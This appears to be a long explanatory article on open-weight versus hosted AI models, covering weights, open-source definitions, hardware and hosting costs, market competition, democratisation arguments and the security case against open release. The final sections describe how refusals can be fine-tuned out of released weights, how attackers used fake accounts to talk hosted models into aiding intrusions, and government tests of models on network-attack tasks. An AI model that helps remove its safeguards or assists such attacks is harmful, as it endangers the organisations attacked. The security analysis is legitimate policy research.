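# Open and Restricted Access to AI Models: Democratisation, the Computer Security and Nuclear Analogies, and Humanitarian Use

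## What open-weight, open-source and restricted-access models are

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) offer different levels of access to their models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run it on their own machines. The American company Anthropic keeps its Claude models on servers, and users reach them over the internet. Some models are open only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and others are used only inside the company that built them.

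People in AI policy have long disagreed about how freely models should circulate. Supporters of open release argue that it spreads innovation and stops a few companies from monopolising the technology. Opponents argue that some models are hazardous enough to need controls like those that computer security and nuclear science apply to their most dangerous knowledge and materials. Both arguments depend on what people receive when a model is released, which varies considerably.

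### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model has billions of them, and together they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights do nothing without inference code, the program that reads them and does the arithmetic. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the British think tank Demos, compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music.

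To run a language model, a computer first loads the weights into memory. A component called the tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The inference code then works through the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. None of this changes the weights. The instructions that Amazon published with its downloadable model Ergo fit the whole procedure, from download to first answer, into about half a dozen lines of code. (The hardware is another matter.)

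Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as well-written medical notes or text in a language the model handles badly, and a training program adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Fine-tuning an existing model takes relatively little data and computing power, so anyone who has the weights can adapt the model without repeating most of that spending.

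Model safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop harmful use, are weaker when anyone can download the weights. Developers train refusals into the weights, and further training can remove them at low cost. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, outside the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but people who download the weights don't have to use it.

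A user of a hosted model, also called a closed model, has no access to the weights. The user types a prompt, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software make requests of another. The model runs on the provider's servers and returns an answer. The provider can therefore see both the prompt and the answer, which matters a great deal if the prompt contains a patient's records. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with everything needed to compute the full set of next-token probabilities for any input. Hosted models do not meet this definition, and the paper argues that the extra information providers offer rarely makes up for the gap when researchers want to draw scientific conclusions.

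Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider uses them to adjust the model, and the customer uses the adjusted model without receiving a copy of it.

### From internal use to full release

AI models can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Later classifications mostly refine that list. The *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, separates API access for ordinary requests from API access for fine-tuning. Five forms of release are enough to discuss most questions of control.

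| Form of release | Who can inspect the model | Who can modify it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vetted access, hosted | Developer; approved users may get deeper tools | Developer; approved users if the terms allow | Developer | Developer, for one user or for all |
| Public hosted access | Developer; users see only outputs | Developer; users through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Developer | Developer, for one user or for all |
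| Open weights | Anyone, but without the full record of how the developer trained it | Anyone, within the licence | Only whoever runs each copy | Nobody, once copies exist |
| Open source | Anyone, including training code and a full description of the data | Anyone, for any purpose | Only whoever runs each copy | Nobody, once copies exist |

Vetted access normally means a hosted model that only approved users can use, as in the programmes some developers run for models with hacking skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Toby Shevlane's work on "structured access", in which a controlled interface lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. A developer can also send the weights themselves to approved researchers, but it then gives up most of these powers, because it has little beyond the recipients' promise not to pass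 the weights on. In both cases the developer decides who qualifies, whereas MAIAM proposes that regulators decide.

The sharpest difference in the table is in the last column. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, or switch the model off. After an open-weight release, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies. The *International AI Safety Report* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

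Users may see this permanence as an advantage, because nobody can remotely switch off or change a model that a hospital has already downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents an economic model of release decisions that treats the inability to recall open weights as a disadvantage, and privacy, local control and resilience when a service fails as advantages. It also includes possible one-time losses from hosted access, for example if attackers compromise the provider.

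Developers can move along this scale over time. An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only a small version, then released larger ones at intervals while it and outside researchers watched for misuse. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November. (Parameters are essentially the weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.) The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends opening access gradually, because developers and defenders can observe each step before the next. A developer can stop at any stage but cannot undo the stages it has completed.

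### Why most downloadable models are not open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI in 2024. An open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the right materials, so the definition also requires the developer to supply three things:

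- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Most downloadable models fail on the second or third item, and some also fail on their licences. When volunteers tested the definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo passed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok did not. BigScience's BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative describes these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models.

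Little has changed since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information the definition requires. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is typical. NVIDIA's catalogue entry lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as "undisclosed". Some models fall in between. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) points to NVIDIA's own Nemotron models, which come with much, but not all, of their training data.

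Companies have reasons to withhold training data, such as copyright risk and trade secrets, but they also have reason to want their models called open. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry about "open-washing", in which a company takes credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to scrutinise or rebuild the model.

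Some critics think even the Initiative's test is too weak, since it accepts a description of the training data instead of the data itself. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that a strict rule would keep open-source AI out of fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing patient records. It also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data. Developers can fine-tune a model without it, but an auditor trying to trace the source of a bias is much more likely to need it.

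Seger observes that most of the harms people fear from open release need only the weights, while many of the benefits, such as understanding and reproducing a model, also need the code, data and documentation. An open-weight release can therefore carry nearly all the risk of a fully open release while providing only part of its value.

### What it takes to run one

Whether a person can use downloaded weights depends first on memory. The basic formula is simple:

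storage in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter, then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save space. This rounding, called quantization, reduces accuracy somewhat. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits needs 500 GB.

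Both figures are minimums. SitePoint notes that files in a popular 4-bit format average about 4.8 bits per parameter because they also store the scaling factors that rounding requires, so the small model takes up 4.8 GB. The computer also has to store intermediate results for the text it is working on. For Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* puts these at another 4.8 GB or so at 16-bit precision with 32,768 tokens of text, roughly the length of a short book. A good laptop or a gaming graphics card with 12 GB of memory can still hold both.

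The trillion-parameter model's weights alone would fill more than three NVIDIA H200s, which are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 141 GB of memory each. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists an eight-GPU server with over 1 TB of GPU memory as the requirement for one model of this size, which leaves room for many users' text or for weights at higher precision.

The largest downloadable models need even more memory. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, most of which are idle at any given moment. This design saves computation but not memory, because every part has to be loaded. The formula gives 1,400 GB at 4 bits. One team ran the model on two servers with eight GPUs each, as described in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200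 141GB*. The weights took up about 103 GB on every GPU, or about 1,640 GB in all.

Few people own such machines. An organisation can rent them, or it can use an open-weight model through a hosting company. The host then sees the prompts, which removes some of the privacy that attracts people to open weights. The alternative is to run a smaller, weaker model. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that fit on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index of general ability, and the best that fit on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

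### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best hosted ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available hosted model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337 on December 3, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

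The lag is smallest on the day of a release and grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier flagships show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. This is close to Raschka's figure, which suggests that neither result is due to the particular scale used. Both compare only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

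The lag of open models also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in hacking is six to seven months.

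In the figures that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the gap between open-weight and hosted models varies widely by test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every hosted model compared, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo led the open-weight models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon designed the second test, which may favour Ergo, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of its hosted competitors. The previous generation of hosted models did worse than Ergo on the same tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 5.7. When hosted models improve that much in one generation, a lag of a few months can still mean a very large difference in capability.

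## The case that open models spread innovation and prevent monopoly

Open-weight models lose less business by lagging a few months behind than one might expect, because most customers don't use the best model available. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from dozens of companies. In December 2025 the best model there scored above 0.7 on an index of general ability, but only about a tenth of the tokens came from models scoring above 0.6. Programmers favoured strong models, while translation mostly used much weaker ones. Supporters of open release want anyone to be able to sell, adapt and build on models for this large middle of the market. They often call this "democratising AI", a phrase that can mean several things.

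### Four meanings of democratisation

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how AI companies used the phrase and found four goals behind it:

- wider use, which means making AI cheaper or easier so that more people can benefit from it;
- wider development, which means helping more people design, build and improve AI systems;
- shared profits, which means spreading the money that AI companies earn;
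- shared governance, which means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over how companies develop, use and release it.

Downloadable weights do most to widen participation in AI development, since anyone with the skill and the hardware can modify the model. They do less to widen use, because a free hosted chatbot is more help to someone who owns only a phone. Open weights can also move income from the companies that train models to those that host and adapt them, but sharing profits beyond the industry requires another mechanism. Seger and colleagues discuss taxes, philanthropy and a "Windfall Clause", under which companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A company could make that promise just as easily whether its models were open or closed.

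Releasing a model's weights does nothing by itself for shared governance. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Stability AI was also unelected, and it made the decision alone. If the public later wanted restrictions, copies of the model would already be in circulation.

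Mostaque also argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so they should be able to build the technology for themselves. This gives people local control over their own copy of a model, though not over what anyone else does with theirs.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratising AI requires democratic decisions about it. They point to early experiments such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered public views on how AI should behave. Meta published model weights at the time and Anthropic did not, so a company can consult the public whether or not it publishes its weights.

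Researchers are often as vague as companies. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that present their work as democratising something and found that 59% did not explain how the work would do so, and 75% did not explain for what purpose.

People can benefit from a model without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. A small number of vetted researchers could run it, and the medicines they find could go to anyone who needs them. The case for open weights is stronger when the benefit depends on many people changing the model in ways its developer would never have thought of or paid for.

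### How released weights spread innovation

The innovation argument begins with the cost of training a leading model, which very few organisations can afford. With downloaded weights, a start-up or university can put its money into the part that is new. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter almost doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. Of those 85, 75 published their weights. The number of closed developers had been stuck at ten since April. (Some of the open developers trained their own models, and others modified existing ones.)

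Outsiders can also serve people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a model small enough to run on a phone, which East African farmers use to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. It also describes speech models that a New Zealand broadcaster built for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so local control can mean keeping some things closed. The BigScience project brought together more than a thousand volunteers to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The volunteers needed organisers and computing power as well as permission. Seger and colleagues note that the start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government funded it.

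Weights are also useful to people who study how models work. A researcher who has them can record the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer, then alter some of those numbers and see how the answer changes, which tests whether a particular part of the network causes a behaviour. A user of a hosted model can normally only vary the question. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later, whereas providers regularly update and retire hosted models. Supporters add that more outside researchers will find more flaws, which is plausible if enough of them have the time and computing power to look.

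Finally, people can build on each other's changes. One developer might adapt a model to Swahili, and a clinic could then fine-tune that version on its own forms without repeating the language work. Meta's Llama shows how quickly this can happen. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials, and someone leaked them within about a week. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that developers produced many variants and that Meta made Llama 2 openly downloadable that July.

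Hugging Face, now the main site for sharing models, held more than 3 million public models in November 2026, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures come from the site's autumn report, as summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技).

Most of those models have hardly any users, though. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%.

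Download counts can mislead. An automated system may fetch the same small model every time it starts, while a hosting company can download a huge model once and serve thousands of customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) therefore used Hugging Face's internal, deduplicated records instead of the public counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads, and excludes copies merely converted to run on a home computer. There is a lot of reuse by any of these measures, but the figure of "3 million models" is a poor guide to how much innovation that reuse produces.

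Some of the reuse is commercially important. According to the summer report, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that American developers had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular hardware. This saved those developers enormous training costs but made them dependent on a handful of Chinese laboratories for the next generation.

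### When self-hosting saves money

Supporters often say that open weights are cheaper because users can run the model themselves. Whether this is true for a particular organisation depends on how much it uses the model:

break-even volume (millions of tokens per month) = monthly server cost ÷ saving per million tokens

Suppose an organisation rents a server with eight GPUs for $15,000 a month. This assumed price works out to a little over $2.50 per GPU per hour, though real rents vary by chip, contract and country. Since the rent is fixed, each extra token costs almost nothing, and the saving per million tokens is the price the organisation would otherwise have paid.

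The table uses two list prices from Hugging Face's autumn report: $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It also uses two averages from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) that combine input and output tokens. Customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens in late November, while accounts whose usage looked human rather than automated paid an average of $0.41 earlier that month.

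| Price avoided, per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Average rate needed, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (Claude Fable 5, output) | 300 million tokens | 114 tokens per second |
| $4.40 (GLM-5.2, output) | 3.4 billion tokens | 1,300 tokens per second |
| $0.41 (OpenRouter, human-style use) | 37 billion tokens | 14,000 tokens per second |
| $0.14 (OpenRouter, all use) | 107 billion tokens | 41,000 tokens per second |

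The first row overstates the case for self-hosting, because an organisation willing to replace Claude Fable 5 with GLM-5.2 can buy GLM-5.2 from a hosting company. At 300 million output tokens a month, this would cost 300 × $4.40 = $1,320, against $15,000 for the server. Nearly all of the saving comes from changing models, which the organisation can do without any hardware.

To justify the server on cost alone, the organisation has to beat the hosting companies, which keep their machines busy by pooling many customers. An office that sends all its requests during a 40-hour week would need to process them about four times as fast as the table suggests, and one server may not manage that. Staff costs make things worse. If a part-time engineer adds $7,500 a month, every threshold rises by half. (On the other side, list prices for output leave out what providers charge for input, so the real break-even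 point in the first two rows is somewhat lower.)

A few companies with heavy, steady demand will save money by running their own servers. For everyone else, privacy and control are better reasons to do so, and the argument that open weights save them money depends on competition between the companies that host the models.

### Rival hosts and lower prices

Any company with enough GPUs can sell access to an open model under the terms of its licence, but needs a contract with the developer to sell access to a closed one. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had a single provider, and none had more than five. Fourteen open models had at least ten, and some had more than twenty.

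Because those hosts sell the same weights, they compete on price. In a typical week, hosts changed the price of an open model 5.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for closed models. Weighted by usage, the figures were 10.5% and 0.9%. Closed models generally kept their launch price, and new versions often cost about the same as the old ones.

The study compared price levels using a regression, which separates the effect of one factor from others. It related the logarithm of each model's price to its measured ability, whether its weights were open, its age, its developer and how much text it could take in. The coefficient for openness was about −2, which means an open model cost roughly 14% (e⁻²) of the price of a comparable closed one. The study's summary rounds this to "90% cheaper". Some of the gap may reflect differences the ability index doesn't measure, such as reliability, support or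 reputation. The discount is smaller at the top of the market. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower.

Hosts of the same model also charged different prices. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more, but speed explained only part of the difference in price. Some hosts may serve a slightly different product, for example by rounding the weights more coarsely or limiting how much text the model can read. A customer who picks the cheapest host may not get the model that did well on the benchmarks.

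Open models have become much more widely used since that study. OpenRouter reports that they handled 31% of tokens on its marketplace in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, while the number of hosts and other providers rose from 78 to 131. The average price of a token fell by 84% between January and November. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

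Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Together with the token shares, this implies that customers pay between seven and ten times as much per token for closed models. An earlier study of the same marketplace, *State of AI* (2026), describes a market in which open models do high-volume, lower-value work, while closed developers can charge high prices for tasks where mistakes are expensive. So open weights put pressure on prices for ordinary tasks, but much less on prices for the most lucrative work.

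These figures warrant caution for two reasons. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and a bank that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in the data. The shares also change quickly. Open models reached 45% of tokens in August 2025 but fell back to 25% by December, largely because xAI had released a popular closed model for programming. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point that year. Competition among closed developers was already preventing a monopoly, at least in 2025, and open models added to that competition.

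### Leaving a supplier

Customers of a closed model depend on one company's prices, rules and survival. If the company retires the model, they have to test their software with a replacement and may lose any fine-tuning they paid for. With open weights, customers can move the model, including any version they have fine-tuned, to another host or to their own machines. Even customers who never move benefit, because a host has less room to raise prices when they can leave.

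Marketplaces such as OpenRouter also make it easier to leave closed models, since a developer can switch by changing little more than a model's name. But few companies seem to spread their work across models. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. Being able to switch matters most when a supplier fails or the customer has a particular reason to distrust it.

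In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, the provider can read her plans, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, adds that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Free versions of chatbots exist, but usually with tighter limits. Running a model on her own laptop avoids both the privacy and payment problems.

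The privacy argument is strong, but it applies only when the model runs on the user's own device, not on a hosting company's servers. Even a local model offers no protection if the police seize the laptop or infect it with spyware. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need, so for now an activist without a powerful computer has to choose between privacy and capability.

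### Bond yields and AI releases

Marketplace prices reflect competition today, so Björkegren also looked at US government bonds for signs of what investors expect in the longer run. In economic theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either extreme abundance or extinction, because in both cases there is less reason to save for the future. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their market price, fell around major AI releases, almost all of which were closed models.

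Björkegren added open-weight releases, which gave a sample of 47 between late 2022 and 2025: 23 open and 24 closed. The method compares yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Since these periods often overlap, it estimates the effects of all the releases together:

daily change in yield = usual drift + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + everything else

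Over successive days, yields on 30-year government bonds fell by a total of 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by a total of 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

The result remained when Björkegren excluded individual releases. A model's test scores, its distance from the frontier and whether it came from China did not explain the result. But the rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his tests he could not distinguish the rise from the normal trend.

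One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread growth more widely. Björkegren suggests something similar, that open models might lead more kinds of firms to borrow to build their own systems, which would push interest rates up. But he also suggests that investors may see a higher risk of catastrophe from open models, which would also push rates up. Release dates may also have coincided with other news. I would not put much weight on evidence from 47 events that has several competing explanations.

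### The July 2026 letter

Companies made the political case for open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The letter compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The companies argue that businesses and public institutions could use cheap, specialised models for everyday work and save expensive ones for the hardest problems. They also argue that competition would spread from models to chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers would keep control of their data. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but claim that openness can improve security. The companies ask the US government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials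 not to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) listed chip and server makers, cloud and software companies, security firms and venture capital funds among the first 25 signatories. The model developers that signed, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights, and none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

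Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A later version lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them.

Most of these positions fit the companies' commercial interests. NVIDIA sells more chips when more organisations run models. Tom's Hardware points out that, unlike Google and Amazon, companies running open weights on their own machines have no in-house chips to use instead of NVIDIA's. Software companies want cheap models to build on. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and Axios notes that cheap open alternatives could squeeze its profits as it prepares to go public. The same is true of OpenAI, but it signed the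 letter anyway. It gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit any company to release anything, and both OpenAI and Google publish smaller open models that restrictions might affect.

A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. The marketplace data support the letter's claims about lower prices and a choice of hosts. But the letter offers no figures for its larger claim that open weights will spread the gains of AI broadly across the economy, and lower token prices alone don't establish it.

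### Who owns the chips, the cloud and the distribution

Critics such as David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker reply that open models leave power concentrated, because even a very open model depends on chips, cloud services and data that a few large companies control. Those companies can profit from open models, since everyone who builds on the models still has to rent or buy the machines. Vili Lehdonvirta and co-authors found that major cloud companies offer GPUs for AI in only a small number of countries. People in other countries can download the weights, but they may have to send their data abroad to run a large model.

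Supporters have a reasonable answer for small models, which run on ordinary laptops and make up most downloads. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, and the growth in hosts to 131 shows that many companies can get enough to enter the business. But none of this helps much with training a new leading model. The letter's own request for wider access to computing power implies that open weights aren't enough, and Seger and colleagues list computing power, internet access and training for people as separate requirements.

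The supply of open-weight models is also concentrated. Seven of the ten most-used developers of these models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of the tokens that such models handle, according to 凤凰网科技. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that two DeepSeek models held the top two places for five consecutive weeks in autumn 2026. These models are a valuable alternative for customers worried about depending on three or four American companies, but less so for those worried about depending on China. Still, anyone who has the weights can run the models without the developer's involvement.

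In September 2026 NVIDIA, the leading chip company, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA hardware to use it. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) describes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In early December the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

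The worry is understandable because more than 18 million people use the site, and its owner could favour some models in search results or make them easier to run on certain chips without removing any. People can copy open weights to other sites, which limits how badly an owner can behave before users leave. But getting users to switch sites is harder than copying files, so the promise of neutrality matters.

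### Whether developers will keep releasing

The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to build. OpenAI published the weights of its early language models, including GPT-2, but kept GPT-3 closed, citing the danger of misuse. Björkegren notes that other observers saw a commercial motive, since OpenAI stopped publishing weights at about the time the models became economically useful. OpenAI released open weights again in 2025 with gpt-oss, but kept its strongest models closed. Any other developer could also decide to withhold its weights once its models are good enough to sell.

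Supporters can answer that if Alibaba stopped publishing tomorrow, the existing Qwen models and their derivatives would still work, and a competitor might gain customers by filling the gap. But users would have no guarantee of new models, and a model that was three months behind the leading models when its developer stopped would be more than a year behind them twelve months later.

The most dependable funders of open models may be companies that earn their money from something else. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models, according to Huang, and each one that people adopt creates demand for chips. But this makes the supply of open models depend on NVIDIA's strategy and management. Gladstein writes that when Huang briefly resigned in 2026, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights would fade. Governments could also fund open models. Mozilla describes a Swiss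 consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Such a project can operate without selling chips or subscriptions as long as a government keeps paying for the computers.

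## The case that hazardous models should not be freely downloadable

A supplier cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This protects users if the supplier changes its mind, but it also lets criminals keep using the model. Opponents of open release accept most downloadable models and worry about the few that could do serious harm. Most of their evidence comes from hacking, where open-weight models improved quickly during 2026.

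### What a provider can do after release

When someone asks a hosted model to help break into a hospital's network, the model may refuse. If it doesn't, a filter may flag the conversation. Staff can then read the account's history, ban the user and look for other accounts making similar requests. They can also fix the weakness that let the request through or, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

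Once a developer releases a model's weights, the model's refusals of harmful requests are the only safeguard left, and people who hold the weights can remove those refusals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, stresses that the developer permanently loses its other safeguards.

Monitoring may matter more than refusals. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used hosted models faced a dilemma. They could set up fake accounts and talk a model into helping, but the provider logged everything. If anyone discovered the attack later, the logs would give away the attackers' techniques, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from using AI agents, meaning models that carry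 out long tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which Saxe describes as the first open-weight model that users widely considered good enough for such work. An attacker can run it in private on eight H200 GPUs. (The arithmetic holds up. At 8 bits per parameter, its roughly 750 billion parameters need about 750 GB, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB.)

Saxe has no figures for how many attackers the logs deterred, and such figures would be hard to collect. But his argument fits the cases Anthropic has described, in which attackers used its hosted Claude models for break-ins and spying. Hosting didn't prevent the misuse, but Anthropic could investigate it because the attackers were using its servers. A commenter on Saxe's essay asks why criminals hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggests that large models are hard to set up and that outside hosting companies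 may also be monitoring use. If so, some of the deterrent remains after an open release, at least for attackers who can't run their own servers.

Saxe doesn't conclude that developers should withhold their models. He expects criminals to build an underground trade in access to open-weight models whatever anyone does. He wants defenders to get access to the strongest hosted models quickly, even if some attackers get access too.

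### How far open models trail at hacking

The best hosted models usually reach a given level of hacking ability first, which gives defenders some time before anyone can download the same ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the best hosted models from four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

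The estimate is a range because AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest suited a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

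The other kind was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, a model had to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so progress on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

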